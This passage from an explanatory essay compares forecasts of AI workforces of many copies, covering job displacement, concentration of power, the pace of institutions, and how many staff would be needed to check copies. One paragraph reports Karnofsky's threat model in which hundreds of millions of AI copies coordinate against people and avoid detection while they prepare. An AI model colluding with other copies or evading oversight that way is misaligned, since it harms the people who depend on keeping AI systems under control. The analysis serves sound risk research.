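| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Research effort up 25-fold a year | Not separate | Experiments | How long this growth lasts |
| Amodei | Millions of copies, 10 to 100 times human speed | Days or weeks without supervision | Physical world, people | Share of steps that stay slow |
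| Cunningham and colleagues | No fixed number | Not separate | Chips, data, people | Speed of progress in algorithms |
| Restrepo | Only the cost of computing | Not separate | Computing power | Whether machines can do all bottleneck work |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Under $25 per human-equivalent hour | Must learn faster than people | Robots, chips, power, politics | Running cost |

Few of the results depend mainly on how fast a single copy thinks. A forecaster who converts computing power into human-equivalent workers gets the same number of workers from many slow copies as from a few fast ones. Speed matters separately only if the model includes steps that must happen in order, as Trammell's does.

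### Displacement, power and slow institutions

Hanson's ems replace people in nearly all jobs, so people have to live on investments, pensions or charity. Those who own part of the new economy become rich as it grows, while those who own nothing depend on others. Restrepo's model has a similar problem even if wages stay at today's level, because nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. Inequality would then depend more on how widely people own that computing than on what they earn.

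A very large workforce of copies could also concentrate power. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a small group could gain control of a country because it would no longer need many people's cooperation. Soldiers can withhold that cooperation by refusing an order, and employees can do so by resigning or reporting a crime. Trammell points out that AI models, unlike human researchers, would presumably not leave a company to start a competitor. He considers this an advantage for research, but it would also remove one way companies lose power. The danger depends on whom the copies obey and whether rivals have equally good AI.

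Karnofsky doubts that competition between AI companies would be enough protection if the machines had goals that conflict with people's, because several hundred million copies could coordinate against people even if different companies owned them. His argument relies on the number of copies, and would work even if each copy thought no faster than a person. It also assumes that the copies would want the same thing and avoid being caught while they prepare, which is a much stronger assumption than that there would be enough hardware to run them.

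Speed matters more for institutions that have to react. If a century of change took a decade, a crisis like the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours, and 20 years' worth of events at the old pace would happen while a legislature spent two years passing a law. Some institutions would adapt much faster than others. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence* gives the example of a criminal group that uses AI to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of people at once, while law enforcement automates much more slowly.

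Companies would face the same problem in supervising their own machines. Steinhardt guessed that his system could work for several human days before it needed correction, so at five times human speed a person would have to check it every few hours. If each copy needed a five-minute check after every 24 hours of human-pace work, a company with a million copies working at human speed would need about 3,500 people checking at any moment, or about 16,500 employees to cover nights and weekends. It would need just as many employees for 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, but each copy would need a check every 29 minutes, and one that went wrong would do 50 times as much damage in an hour without supervision.

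Governments could react sooner by deciding in advance what would make them act. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. They suggest that officials revise their plans if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. The translation of Bun arguably comes close to the first, though Sumner corrected the copies throughout. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which would be about halfway to the second if "led" counted as automated.
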